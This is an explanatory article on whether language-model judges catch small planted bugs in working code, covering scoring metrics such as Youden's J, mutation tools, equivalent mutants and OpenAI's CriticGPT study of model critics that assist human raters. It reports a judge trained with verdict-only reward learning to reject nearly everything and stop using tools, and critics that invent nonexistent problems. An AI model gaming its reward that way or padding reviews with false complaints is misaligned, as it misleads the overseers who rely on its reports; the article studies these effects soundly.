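# Whether language-model judges catch subtle bugs planted in working code

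## What the judge is asked and how its answers are scored

A model judge is a language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, used to decide whether a program does what its description requires. The judge receives the description and the code and returns a verdict, usually without running the program. To test these verdicts, researchers put one small fault (a planted bug) into a working program and see whether the verdict changes from "correct" to "faulty". The bug is subtle because the altered program typically still gives the right answer on most inputs.

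Using language models as judges in software engineering is a new practice. In their survey *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) found one study from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from roughly the first seven months of 2025.

### Why anyone asks a model

Programmers usually check a program with a test suite, a set of inputs and expected results that the program either passes or fails. Where a good suite exists, there is little reason to ask a language model to judge the code. But somebody has to write the tests and set up a machine to run the program, and He and colleagues note that tests are hard to construct for some jobs, such as web scraping or training an AI model. Existing suites can also be weak. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reports that a function with an empty body passed the tests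 for 9 of the 230 Java problems in the CoderEval benchmark.

Programming contests have thorough tests, but the organisers hide them. As Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond the Verdict*, a contestant gets a limited number of submissions and usually learns only the verdict or a score, never the input on which the program failed. A model that could judge a program beforehand would save submissions. A judge could also reduce the computation needed for checking. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) study a judge that uses as little computation as possible, a model that answers with the single word Yes or No. They would use signals of this kind to decide which programs should get more computationally demanding checks, but not to replace those checks.

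### One function in four versions

The example is a short Python function that takes a list of exam scores and a pass mark. Its description is the text between the triple quotation marks.

```python
def pass_share(scores, mark):
    """Return the fraction of scores that are at least mark.
    Return 0.0 if scores is empty."""
    if not scores:
        return 0.0
    passed = 0
    for s in scores:
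        if s >= mark:
            passed += 1
    return passed / len(scores)
```

For the scores 40, 50 and 60 and a pass mark of 50, the function returns two thirds, which is right.

Changing `>=` to `>` produces a mutant, a copy of the function with one small automatic change. This mutant has an off-by-one error, so a candidate who scores exactly 50 no longer passes. The function now returns one third for the same three scores. It still correctly returns one half for the scores 40 and 60, because only a list that includes a score of exactly 50 can expose the error.

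Deleting the two lines that handle an empty list creates a different bug. The code still works on every non-empty list, but it divides by zero and crashes on an empty one.

The last version is correct but unusual:

```python
def pass_share(scores, mark):
    return sum(s >= mark for s in scores) / max(len(scores), 1)
```

Python counts a true comparison as 1, so the sum is the number of passes. For an empty list, the function divides 0 by 1 and returns 0.0. It is a behaviour-preserving rewrite, meaning that it gives the same result as the original on every input. Like the unguarded version, it has no visible check for an empty list, so a judge that relies on familiar code patterns could easily confuse the two.

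| Version | Ideal verdict | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Original | correct | none exists |
| Mutant with `>` | faulty | scores [50], mark 50: returns 0.0 instead of 1.0 |
| Unguarded | faulty | scores [], mark 50: crashes instead of returning 0.0 |
| Compact rewrite | correct | none exists |

A counterexample is a legal input on which the program demonstrably gives the wrong result. The description is about scores, so a list of words is not a legal input. It would crash the original program as well, so it would prove nothing.

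### Four ways of putting the question

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a yes/no verdict on one program. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, give the model the requirement and the code, ask "Does the code meet the requirement?" and permit only Yes or No. The correct answers for the four versions above are yes, no, no and yes. Some researchers instead ask for a score from 1 to 5, but this works poorly for judging correctness. When Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, had ten open models score a right and a wrong program separately on that scale, between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied, depending on the model. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes code judges' decisions as sensitive to the model, the task format and the prompt design, so a catch rate can change when the model or the prompt does.

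Jiang and colleagues prefer to show the judge two programs and ask which one is right. They allow no ties, so guessing scores 50%, and they present every pair in both orders because some judges tend to choose the program in a particular position. Swapping the order moved accuracy by up to 14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, tended to choose the second program. In the running example, the judge should prefer the original to the mutant in either order. But the question has no single right answer if both programs are wrong, like the mutant and the unguarded version, or both are right, like the original and the compact rewrite. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by discarding every problem for which their sampled programs were all right or all wrong. A programmer with a single program to approve can't assume that exactly one of two candidates is correct.

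In a written critique, the judge has to name the fault. For the mutant, it should point out that a score equal to the mark counts as a pass and that `>` excludes it. A judge might reject the mutant for a bad reason, such as the function not checking that the scores are numbers, and a yes/no test would still record a success. Critiques reveal these cases, but they also have to be graded. Jin and Chen used another model judge, GPT-4o from 2024, to compare each explanation with the known type of the fault.

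An agentic judge may run code and build its own tests before it answers. Deng and colleagues give their judge an isolated computer, but not the official tests or a model solution. The judge submits a verdict, a written diagnosis and a small program that generates one input. Separate software checks that the input is legal and runs the judged program on it. If the program fails, this proves the fault, regardless of the quality of the diagnosis. Three competitive programmers also read 400 of the diagnoses. Among programs that compiled, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the diagnoses they considered correct and for 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones, so a working counterexample is a decent but imperfect sign that the judge understood the fault. Passing tests cannot prove that a program is correct, so a judge that tries a hundred inputs on the compact rewrite and sees no failure has only good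 evidence that the rewrite is correct.

### Two kinds of error

Each verdict on a single program falls into one of four cells.

| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | right | false rejection |
| Program is faulty | false acceptance | catch |

The catch rate is the share of faulty programs that the judge calls faulty, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty programs that it accepts. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the judge calls faulty. If a judge catches the missing guard in the example but misses the `>`, and accepts both correct versions, its catch rate is 50% and its false-rejection rate is zero.

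Jin and Chen, like Crupi and colleagues, treat "correct" as the positive result, so a "false positive" in their papers is a faulty program that the judge accepts. If the judge is seen as a bug detector, the same error is a false negative.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It combines the two rows of the table, so it depends on how many correct and faulty programs the tester included. For example, Deng and colleagues built a set named USACO-Judge from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad, with 300 correct programs and 600 faulty ones. A judge that called every program faulty would score 66.7%.

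Real models score close to that number. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) scored 66.4% on the easier problems and 64.6% on the harder ones, and GPT-OSS-120B (2025) scored 60.7% and 66.9%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether these models rejected everything, because a judge with some ability to tell faulty programs from correct ones can get the same score. For example, a judge that catches two thirds of the faulty programs and wrongly rejects one third of the correct ones also scores 66.7%.

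The problem is worse on a set with no correct programs, because a judge that always rejects scores 100%. Deng and colleagues also used such a set, drawn from a Chinese contest site, and their results on its harder part show why a catch rate alone can be misleading. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected 87.6% of the faulty programs but produced a working counterexample for only 10.9%. When it could run code, it rejected only 67.4% but produced counterexamples for 31.5%. Some of the extra rejections without tools may have had a real basis that the model could not turn into a failing input, but many probably came from a tendency to reject.

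Training can teach a judge this habit. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues trained a judge on programs of which 85% were faulty and rewarded it only for the right verdict. The judge's reward rose while its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to fewer than one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

When faults are rare, a judge can achieve high accuracy by approving everything. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 chatbot responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and was 85% accurate overall, while the other caught only 57% but was 90% accurate. A judge that approved every response would be more accurate than either, at 91.7%.

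### Catch rate minus false-rejection rate

The remedy that Collot and colleagues recommend comes from medical testing, where it goes by the name of Youden's J:

J = catch rate − false-rejection rate

A perfect judge has a J of 1, or 100 percentage points. A judge that ignores the program and answers "faulty" with a fixed probability *p* rejects a share *p* of both the faulty and the correct programs, so its J is *p* − *p*, or zero. This is true of a judge that always rejects (*p* = 1), always accepts (*p* = 0) or flips a coin. The proportion of faulty to correct programs doesn't affect J, because each rate uses only its own row of the table. Many papers report balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct programs accepted. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. A balanced accuracy of 57% corresponds to a J of 14 points, and one of 75%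 to a J of 50.

When a judge is used to compare code-writing models, the measured gap between their fault rates is the true gap multiplied by J. For example, a judge with a catch rate of 80% and a false-rejection rate of 30% has a J of 50 points. If one model writes faulty programs 30% of the time and another 50%, this judge will reject 45% of the first model's programs and 55% of the second's, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 10.

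The table below works out J for some published results. The sets differ in difficulty, so only rows on the same set are comparable.

| Judge | Programs | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | J (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "faulty" | any | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo (2023), Crupi and colleagues | CoderEval, Java | 50% | 28% | 22 |
| GPT-4-turbo (2023), Crupi and colleagues | CoderEval, Python | 65% | 54% | 11 |
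| Llama-3.1-8B (2024), Jin and Chen | MBPP, short Python tasks | 99.6% | 91.9% | 7.7 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash (2025), Jin and Chen | MBPP, short Python tasks | 88.9% | 35.1% | 53.8 |
| Arbiter (2026), runs code, Deng and colleagues | USACO-Judge, harder problems | 89.0% | 23.3% | 65.7 |
| Arbiter with an extra penalty for false acceptance, Deng and colleagues | USACO-Judge, harder problems | 92.6% | 37.1% | 55.5 |

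Llama-3.1-8B has the highest catch rate of the real judges in the table but the lowest J. Arbiter is the agentic judge that Deng and colleagues trained from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its two rows are calculated from the precision and recall they report. The extra penalty raised Arbiter's catch rate by 3.6 points and its false rejection rate by 13.8 points.

That trade might still be worth making. J weighs both errors equally, but a team guarding a payment system may well accept many false alarms to avoid one missed fault. J also doesn't measure how far a user can trust an alarm, which depends on how common faults are. With the judge from the worked example (80% and 30%), 73% of "faulty" verdicts are right when half the programs are faulty, but only 23% are right when one program in ten is faulty.

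### Giving each correct program a faulty twin

Even with both rates, a comparison can mislead if the correct and faulty programs differ in other ways. The faulty ones may be longer or answer harder problems, and the judge may respond to that. Jin and Chen therefore use a paired design, in which they show the judge a correct program and a buggy one for each of more than 700 tasks, in separate questions with the same requirement text. In the running example, the original and the `>` mutant are such a pair, differing by a single character. If the judge accepts the original and rejects the mutant, length, topic and general style cannot be the reason.

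A judge can treat a pair in four ways. It can get both twins right, reject both, accept both, or get both wrong by rejecting the correct twin and accepting the faulty one. Write *D*, *R*, *A* and *I* for the shares of pairs that end in each way. The catch rate is *D* + *R*, since the judge rejected the faulty twin in those pairs. The false-rejection rate is *R* + *I*. Subtracting gives

J = (*D* + *R*) − (*R* + *I*) = *D* − *I*

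and every pair in which both twins received the same verdict has cancelled. A habit of saying "wrong" fills up *R* and adds nothing to the score.

A judge can have a high catch rate because it rejects almost every program. Llama-3.1-8B caught 99.6% of the faulty programs but accepted only 8.1% of the correct ones. It therefore judged both programs correctly in at most 8.1% of the pairs, and it rejected both in at least 91%.

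All of this assumes that the faulty copy really is faulty. Replacing `s >= mark` with `not s < mark` changes the function's text but not its behaviour for ordinary numbers. A tester who labelled that copy "faulty" would count the judge's correct answer as a false acceptance.

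## How the faulty programs are made

Testers get faulty programs in four ways. A mutation tool can alter working code by fixed rules, a person can insert a bug by hand, a language model can write one, or the tester can collect programs that were already wrong. The method affects how hard the bugs are to spot and how often a program labeled faulty is actually correct.

### Mutation tools

Programmers built mutation tools to check test suites. A tool such as mutmut for Python or PIT for Java makes many mutants of a program and runs the test suite on each one. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite has "killed" it. A suite that kills few mutants would probably miss real bugs too. In an experiment on judges, researchers give the mutants to a language model instead, and its verdict replaces the test result.

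The tool's rules are its mutation operators. Most rows of this table apply one to the exam-score function from the previous section.

| Operator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a comparison | `if s >= mark:` | `if s > mark:` |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `return passed / len(scores)` | `return passed * len(scores)` |
| Change a constant | `passed = 0` | `passed = 1` |
| Delete a statement | `passed += 1` | `pass` (Python's "do nothing") |
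| Insert an absolute value | `if s >= mark:` | `if abs(s) >= mark:` |
| Replace a logical operator | `if low < s and s < high:` | `if low < s or s < high:` |
| Insert an increment (C, Java) | `return count;` | `return count++;` |

These rules don't depend on what the program is for, so their effects vary widely. Starting the count at 1 gives a wrong answer for every non-empty list, but multiplying instead of dividing still gives the right answer when the list has only one score or when nobody passed. A tool can make thousands of such mutants with almost no effort, and the tester always knows which line changed. However, no rule in the table can reproduce the kind of bug a programmer writes after misreading the description.

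### Bugs inserted by hand

QuixBugs, a collection from 2017, contains 40 short programs, each with a bug on a single line. One of them counts the 1s in the binary form of a number:

```python
def bitcount(n):
    count = 0
    while n:
        n ^= n - 1
        count += 1
    return count
```

The line `n ^= n - 1` should be `n &= n - 1`, which removes the last 1 from the number's binary form. This one wrong character keeps the program from ever finishing when the number is positive. Running the program once on such a number would expose the bug, but it can be subtle to a reader, who has to work out what the two bit operations do.

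HumanEval is OpenAI's set of 164 Python problems with solutions and tests. HumanEvalFix, the bug-fixing part of the HumanEvalPack family of benchmarks built on HumanEval, has a faulty version of each solution. The faulty versions differ from the correct ones by 1.1 lines on average, according to *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's contractors also inserted bugs by hand in a later experiment on model-written critiques.

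This work is slow, so the sets are small. If a judge catches 80% of 40 faulty programs, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points. With 164 programs, it is still about 6.

Most of these sets were also made to test whether a model can repair a program rather than judge one. *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT* (2023) describes an early use of QuixBugs. The researchers removed the comments from each faulty Python program, asked ChatGPT "Does this program have a bug? How to fix it?" several times, and checked the answers by hand. Every program had a bug, so a model that always answered yes would have got the first question right. QuixBugs and HumanEvalFix both include the correct versions, so a tester can use either set to pair each faulty program with its correct version.

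### Bugs written by a model

A language model can write many faulty programs without following a fixed list of changes. The early results were often crude. DebugBench (2024) contains 4,253 faulty programs in three languages, which GPT-4 made from solutions to problems on the practice site LeetCode. Szalontai and colleagues found that 832 of its 1,414 Python programs have syntax errors, so they cannot run. GPT-4 left comments such as "Here is the bug" in other programs. A judge can reject all of these programs without understanding what they do.

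Szalontai and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a model on mistakes people had made. They started from Project CodeNet, a public archive of almost 14 million submissions to programming problems. They paired wrong and accepted submissions by the same person to the same problem, and kept the pairs in which the two programs were at least 70% similar. Further filtering left 10,310 pairs, which they used to train WizardCoder-13B, an open model from 2023, to turn a correct program into a faulty one.

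The model writes the bug as a diff, a list of the lines to delete and the lines to insert. For the `>` mutant, the diff would delete `if s >= mark:` and insert `if s > mark:`. Szalontai and colleagues had more success with diffs than with asking models to write out the whole faulty program, because the models often returned the original program unchanged.

They then gave the trained model 3,438 correct programs from six public collections and sampled ten diffs for each. They threw out duplicates, programs that Python could not parse, programs that had changed too much, and programs that passed all the tests. They kept 12,629 of roughly 34,000 attempts, a little over a third. In the resulting dataset, MegaBugFix, the typical correct program is 11 lines long, and the typical diff deletes or inserts three lines in total.

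One filter on the training data required the deleted and inserted text to be less than 80% alike after sorting the characters. Szalontai and colleagues used it to exclude harmless changes such as `a+b` to `b+a`, but it would also exclude subtle bugs such as an off-by-one error that replaces `if s >= mark:` with `if s > mark:`, since those lines are about 96% alike on this measure. The trained model could still produce such an error, and many of the finished pairs are nearly identical, but few of its training examples can have contained such small changes.

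Other groups constrain the model with instructions. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) has a model write mutants that each change exactly one line, partly because models given more freedom produce more code that doesn't compile. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) also note that model-written mutants include many duplicates and only partly resemble real bugs. Their method, SMART, trains the model further and gives it examples retrieved to suit the code it is mutating. They report that SMART lets models with about 7 billion parameters match or surpass GPT-4o (2024) at writing mutants.

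The SWE-Mutation benchmark has 2,636 faulty variants made from 800 originals. Some of the variants come from an agent, a model that works in several steps and can use tools. The benchmark's main result concerns test suites rather than judges, but it is relevant to whether planted bugs are realistic.

### Programs that were already wrong

The last method is to collect accidental mistakes, such as rejected submissions from programming contests. Researchers can also use a software project's version history to recover the program as it was before a bug fix. Defects4J, started in 2014, has 357 such bugs from five Java programs, and BugsInPy has 493 from 17 Python projects.

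Planted bugs make better experiments than real bugs from rejected programs, because the tester knows that the fault is the only difference between the working and faulty versions. A person who corrects a rejected program may also tidy it, and a judge might then respond to the tidying.

### Mutants that contain no bug

Some changes to a program do not change what it does. The course notes *Lecture 2* give a short Java example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

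```java
if (a < b) return a;
return b;
```

Changing `<` to `>` makes the function return 2 instead of 1 for the numbers 1 and 2. Changing `<` to `<=` affects only which of two equal numbers the function returns, so no input can expose the change. This makes it an equivalent mutant, like the copy with `not s < mark` in the previous section.

Two rows of the operator table can produce mutants that behave exactly like the original program. In C and Java, `return count++` returns the value `count` had before the addition, so the addition has no effect if `count` exists only inside the function. Inserting `abs` changes the exam-score function only if a score can be negative. The description does not specify whether it can, so whether the mutant has a bug depends on which inputs the tester considers legal.

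How much equivalent mutants distort a result when a tester labels them faulty depends on how common they are. Let *e* be their share, *c* the judge's catch rate on real faults and *f* its false-rejection rate. If the judge rejects an equivalent mutant about as often as it rejects an original, then

measured catch rate = (1 − *e*)*c* + *ef*

measured J = (1 − *e*)(*c* − *f*)

For example, a judge with a catch rate of 80% and a false-rejection rate of 10% has a J of 70 points. If a fifth of the mutants are equivalent, its measured catch rate is 66% and its measured J is 56. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. At 39%, a perfect judge would appear to catch only 61% of the bugs.

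No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, but partial methods exist. For instance, if a compiler turns both versions into identical machine code, they must be equivalent. This check misses many equivalent mutants because they produce different machine code.

Shu and colleagues tested whether language models could better detect when a mutant behaves the same as the original program. They used 3,302 pairs of an original and a mutant in Java and 1,088 in C, half for training and half for testing. They gave some models both versions in a prompt and asked whether the two were "semantically equal", yes or no. They first trained other models on the labelled training pairs. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the two answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 53.6% in Java and 19.4% in C with only the prompt. The best trained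 models scored 86.6% in Java and 91.6% in C.

GPT-4's score drops sharply in C mostly because 83% of the C mutants are equivalent, compared with 15% of the Java mutants. The reported scores imply that GPT-4 labelled almost every mutant different in both languages, and recognised only about 9% of the equivalent mutants in Java and 5% in C. Those errors barely lower the score when equivalent mutants are rare. The average recall that Shu and colleagues report equals balanced accuracy, so it can be converted to J, which here is the share of real changes the model labelled different minus the share of equivalent mutants it labelled different.

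| Model and method | J in Java (points) | J in C (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023), prompt only | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (2024), prompt only | 22.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024), prompt with three examples | −6.9 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, trained on labelled pairs | 53.9 | 80.0 |
| CodeT5+, trained on labelled pairs | 65.6 | 84.6 |

The scores after training are probably too high. All the mutants come from 19 Java and 18 C programs, and Shu and colleagues split the pairs at random, so the training and test halves almost certainly contain mutants of the same programs. In C, a simple decision tree also correctly classified all 146 mutants with an inserted absolute value. The tree could use the name of the operator, which alone may have been enough to classify them.

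The prompted models all date from 2024 or earlier and had to reply with a single word. The study shows that they could not reliably remove equivalent mutants from a test set, but it does not show whether 2026 models can.

### Labels that depend on tests

The usual way to remove equivalent mutants is to run the tests and keep only the programs that fail, as Szalontai and colleagues did. A failed test is good evidence of a bug, but this rule also discards real bugs that the tests miss. If no test for the exam-score function includes a score equal to the pass mark, the `>` mutant passes every test and is discarded. The discarded bugs are likely to include some of the most subtle ones, so a set built this way may make judges look better than they are.

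*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) targets these missing bugs. It shows a model the existing tests and asks for mutants that expose weaknesses in them. It then uses a larger test suite to check whether each mutant is faulty. The larger suites come from EvalPlus, which adds tests to 164 problems from HumanEval and 378 from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. The paper notes that these suites "are not perfect either", and a faulty mutant that passes both sets of tests would still get the wrong label.

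The program labelled "correct" can also be wrong. It usually gets that label by passing tests, and in CoderEval even an empty function sometimes passes. A judge that rejects a mislabelled program is right, but the tester would count the rejection as false.

A correct program can also fail a test. The software for MegaBugFix stops any test that uses more than 2 gigabytes of memory and records it as a failure. This is sensible when a bug causes an endless loop, but it would also count a correct program as faulty if it used too much memory. A counterexample that a person can check against the description avoids most of these errors, though few large sets provide one for every program.

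### Whether planted bugs resemble real ones

The argument that small artificial faults can stand in for real ones is almost fifty years old. It rests on two assumptions about programmers and tests.

Passing tests cannot prove a program right, so Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assume that it was written by a competent programmer who understood the task. If the program is wrong, it is at least "close" to a right one, so the tests mainly have to rule out the program's near neighbours, such as mutants.

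Real mistakes can still involve several lines. The coupling effect is meant to cover these. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) claimed that in many cases tests that "uncover simple errors are also effective in uncovering much more complex errors". For example, a list with a score exactly equal to the pass mark exposes the `>` mutant and would also expose many larger mistakes in handling the pass mark. *Test vs Mutant* still relies on both assumptions to justify its one-line changes.

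Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, checked the argument against 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs. They asked whether test suites that kill more mutants also find more real faults. Suites that run more of the code tend to do both, so the researchers controlled for how much each suite ran, and they still found a statistically significant correlation. For 73% of the faults, suites that exposed the fault also killed more mutants. The other faults included swapped arguments, wrong type conversions and changes to a whole algorithm, which the common operators imitate badly or not at all.

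This result supports using mutants to compare test suites, but it does not show that a typical mutant resembles a typical bug. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests failed on each and why. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly linked to a real fault, while about half of the faults were strongly linked to at least one mutant. A large pool can contain good substitutes for many bugs even if most of its mutants are poor substitutes. A catch rate averages over the whole pool, so it mostly reflects the poor ones.

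A deeper problem with applying this research to model judges is that the coupling effect is a claim about inputs, namely that an input that triggers a small fault often triggers a larger one too. A judge that only reads the code doesn't run it on any inputs, so the effect may not hold. The judge might notice a suspicious `>` and miss a function that computes the wrong quantity in clean, consistent code, or do the reverse. Neither the studies by Just and colleagues nor the earlier ones show which is more likely.

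Bugs made with more thought are harder for tests to find. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. In SWE-Mutation, test suites written by language models detected an average of 71.04% of conventional mutants, but only 39.81% of those made by an agent. High scores on conventional mutants are therefore weak evidence of an ability to catch bugs that a person or model designed to be hard. But harder bugs are not necessarily more realistic. If Andrews is right about hand-inserted faults, a benchmark of deliberately difficult bugs could make a judge look worse than it would be on ordinary mistakes.

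Szalontai and colleagues trained four small models on their own set, MegaBugFix, leaving out the programs that came from HumanEval. All four became better at repairing the bugs in HumanEvalFix and in the Python part of MdEval, another debugging benchmark. They take this as a sign that the bugs in MegaBugFix are realistic. I think it is weak evidence, because people planted the bugs in HumanEvalFix too, and models this small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, may have learned only what a repair task looks like. Better evidence is that the bug-writing model learned from people's real mistakes, although those were mistakes in short exercises rather than in large projects.

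### Programs the judge has seen before

HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs have been public for years, and many copies of their solutions are online. A model trained on public code may well have seen these solutions. It could then reject a mutant because it differs from a familiar solution, without working out what the changed line does.

A judge that accepted familiar code and rejected departures from it would get a high J even when each faulty program is paired with its correct original, because only the original would be familiar. MegaBugFix also has this weakness, since about a third of its faulty programs started from HumanEval, MBPP or QuixBugs.

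Outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on. *The GitHub Recent Bugs Dataset for Evaluating LLM-based Debugging Applications* notes that OpenAI does not disclose enough about its training data. The researchers instead searched the training data of StarCoder, an open model, for the faulty code and bug-revealing tests in Defects4J, assuming that model developers gather similar material. A match makes it likely that other models were trained on the same text, but finding no match would prove little about a model trained on different data.

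New programs reduce the risk, so the 2026 contest problems that Deng and colleagues used have an advantage, at least for models trained before those contests. A tester can also rewrite a familiar program before planting the bug. In the compact version of the exam-score function, for instance, the tester could change `s >= mark` to `s > mark` and show the judge both compact versions. Neither would match the usual solution, so the judge could not tell them apart just by remembering that solution.

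## Experiments with planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2024) describes an experiment in which people planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and other people and language models tried to find them. One of the models was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained for the task. A year later, Crupi and colleagues took programs that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had already accepted, and made a buggy mutant and a harmless rewrite of each. These models are now several generations old, so the exact percentages matter less than the reasons behind them.

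### How OpenAI planted its bugs

Paid contractors compare ChatGPT's answers, and part of its training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. If the contractors overlook a bug, the training rewards faulty code. CriticGPT was meant to help the contractors by writing comments on the code, each attached to a quoted passage.

To get code with known faults, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to edit ChatGPT's answers, most of them short pieces of Python. One of their illustrations is a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists:

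```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor replaces the last line with `return [[]] * n`. For *n* = 3, both versions return `[[], [], []]`, so a test that only compares the returned value would pass both. But the list returned by the edited version contains the same inner list three times, so adding an item to one adds it to all three.

The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran a model critic on the edited code and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler. By simple probability, a bug that the critic finds 80% of the time would survive the check about half the time, and one that it finds 99% of the time would survive only 3%. The check therefore removed bugs that were easy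 for models to find, but no similar check did this for people, which probably put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison that followed.

### What people and models caught

The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors read critiques from people and models without knowing who had written them, and rated each one from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug. A critique that rejected the code for the wrong reason therefore did not count as a catch.

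Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues give the three catch rates in a bar chart without printing the numbers. Another of their charts compares several versions of the two models on an axis marked at 70% and 80%, so the models' catch rates were roughly in that region, and the human rate was well below it.

McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people working alone made fewer comments. Some were also unfamiliar with the particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard. The result applies to these contractors, and the researchers thought some people could surely beat the models.

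Training on critiques raised the catch rate more than a moderate increase in the model's size would have. By a rough extrapolation, a ChatGPT-style model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT's catch rate.

The experiment can't provide a value for J, the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate. Both sets used to evaluate critiques contained only programs with known bugs, so critics had no correct programs to wrongly reject. The closest substitute is how often a critique of faulty code also included a complaint about something that was not a problem.

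### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

Contractors recorded two kinds of unhelpful comment: invented problems and nitpicks, which are real but trivial complaints. Both were much more common in the models' critiques than in people's. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, and contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced fewer than CriticGPT but more than people working alone. The paper also reports these rates only as bars in a chart, but McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rate as "still quite high".

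The models that reported more nonexistent problems also caught more of the planted bugs. A critique with ten complaints has more chances to include the right one than a critique with two. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) describes the same effect in judges of class diagrams (drawings of a program's structure), where a judge that lists many issues can match more planted defects even when many of the issues are invalid.

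OpenAI used a search procedure to control this trade-off. It relies on a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how highly contractors would rate a critique. The search works as follows:

1. Force CriticGPT to start a comment by quoting a passage of the code, and sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Make CriticGPT add another quoted passage and comment to each, again with four continuations.
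4. Continue until there have been four rounds, which produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. Choose the critique with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus per quoted passage favors longer critiques. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 2.0, and another quotes four and has a score of 1.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 2.1, but with a bonus of 0.2, the longer one wins by 2.5 to 2.4. OpenAI tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five quoted passages, and used the one that averaged four for most of its results.

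Longer critiques found more of the serious problems but also contained more false or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would be best for training ChatGPT. False complaints can harm that training because trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading them, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges.

### Planted bugs and ChatGPT's own

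McAleese and colleagues also tested the critics on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating work. These bugs were less severe on average than the planted ones and, unsurprisingly, easier for people to find, since a person had already found each of them.

CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on these natural bugs. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones only 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. One reason was that it had learned to leave out types of error that contractors rarely planted.

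Neither set included natural bugs that people had overlooked, for which a critic would be most useful. Some evidence on those comes from ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of them, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. A second contractor working without critiques gave such answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. However, most of these answers were not code.

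The critics did badly on hard contest problems. McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to each problem, then paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early model, without the search procedure, did not significantly help them. The errors in the failing programs were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, and a program based on a wrong idea about the problem may have no single suspicious line for a critic to quote.

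### A mutant and a harmless rewrite of the same program

Crupi and colleagues started with 332 functions, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, that had passed the tests and that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had judged correct. The mutation tool Universalmutator produced a set of mutants for each function, and the researchers picked one from each set at random.

They also rewrote each function by hand in a way that should not affect its behaviour. They tried the possible changes in a fixed order and used the first that fitted the function.

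| Harmless change | Java functions | Python functions |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or the reverse | 59 | 3 |
| Swap the two branches of an `if` | 45 | 23 |
| Swap two independent statements | 45 | 30 |
| Reverse the meaning of a true/false variable | 0 | 2 |
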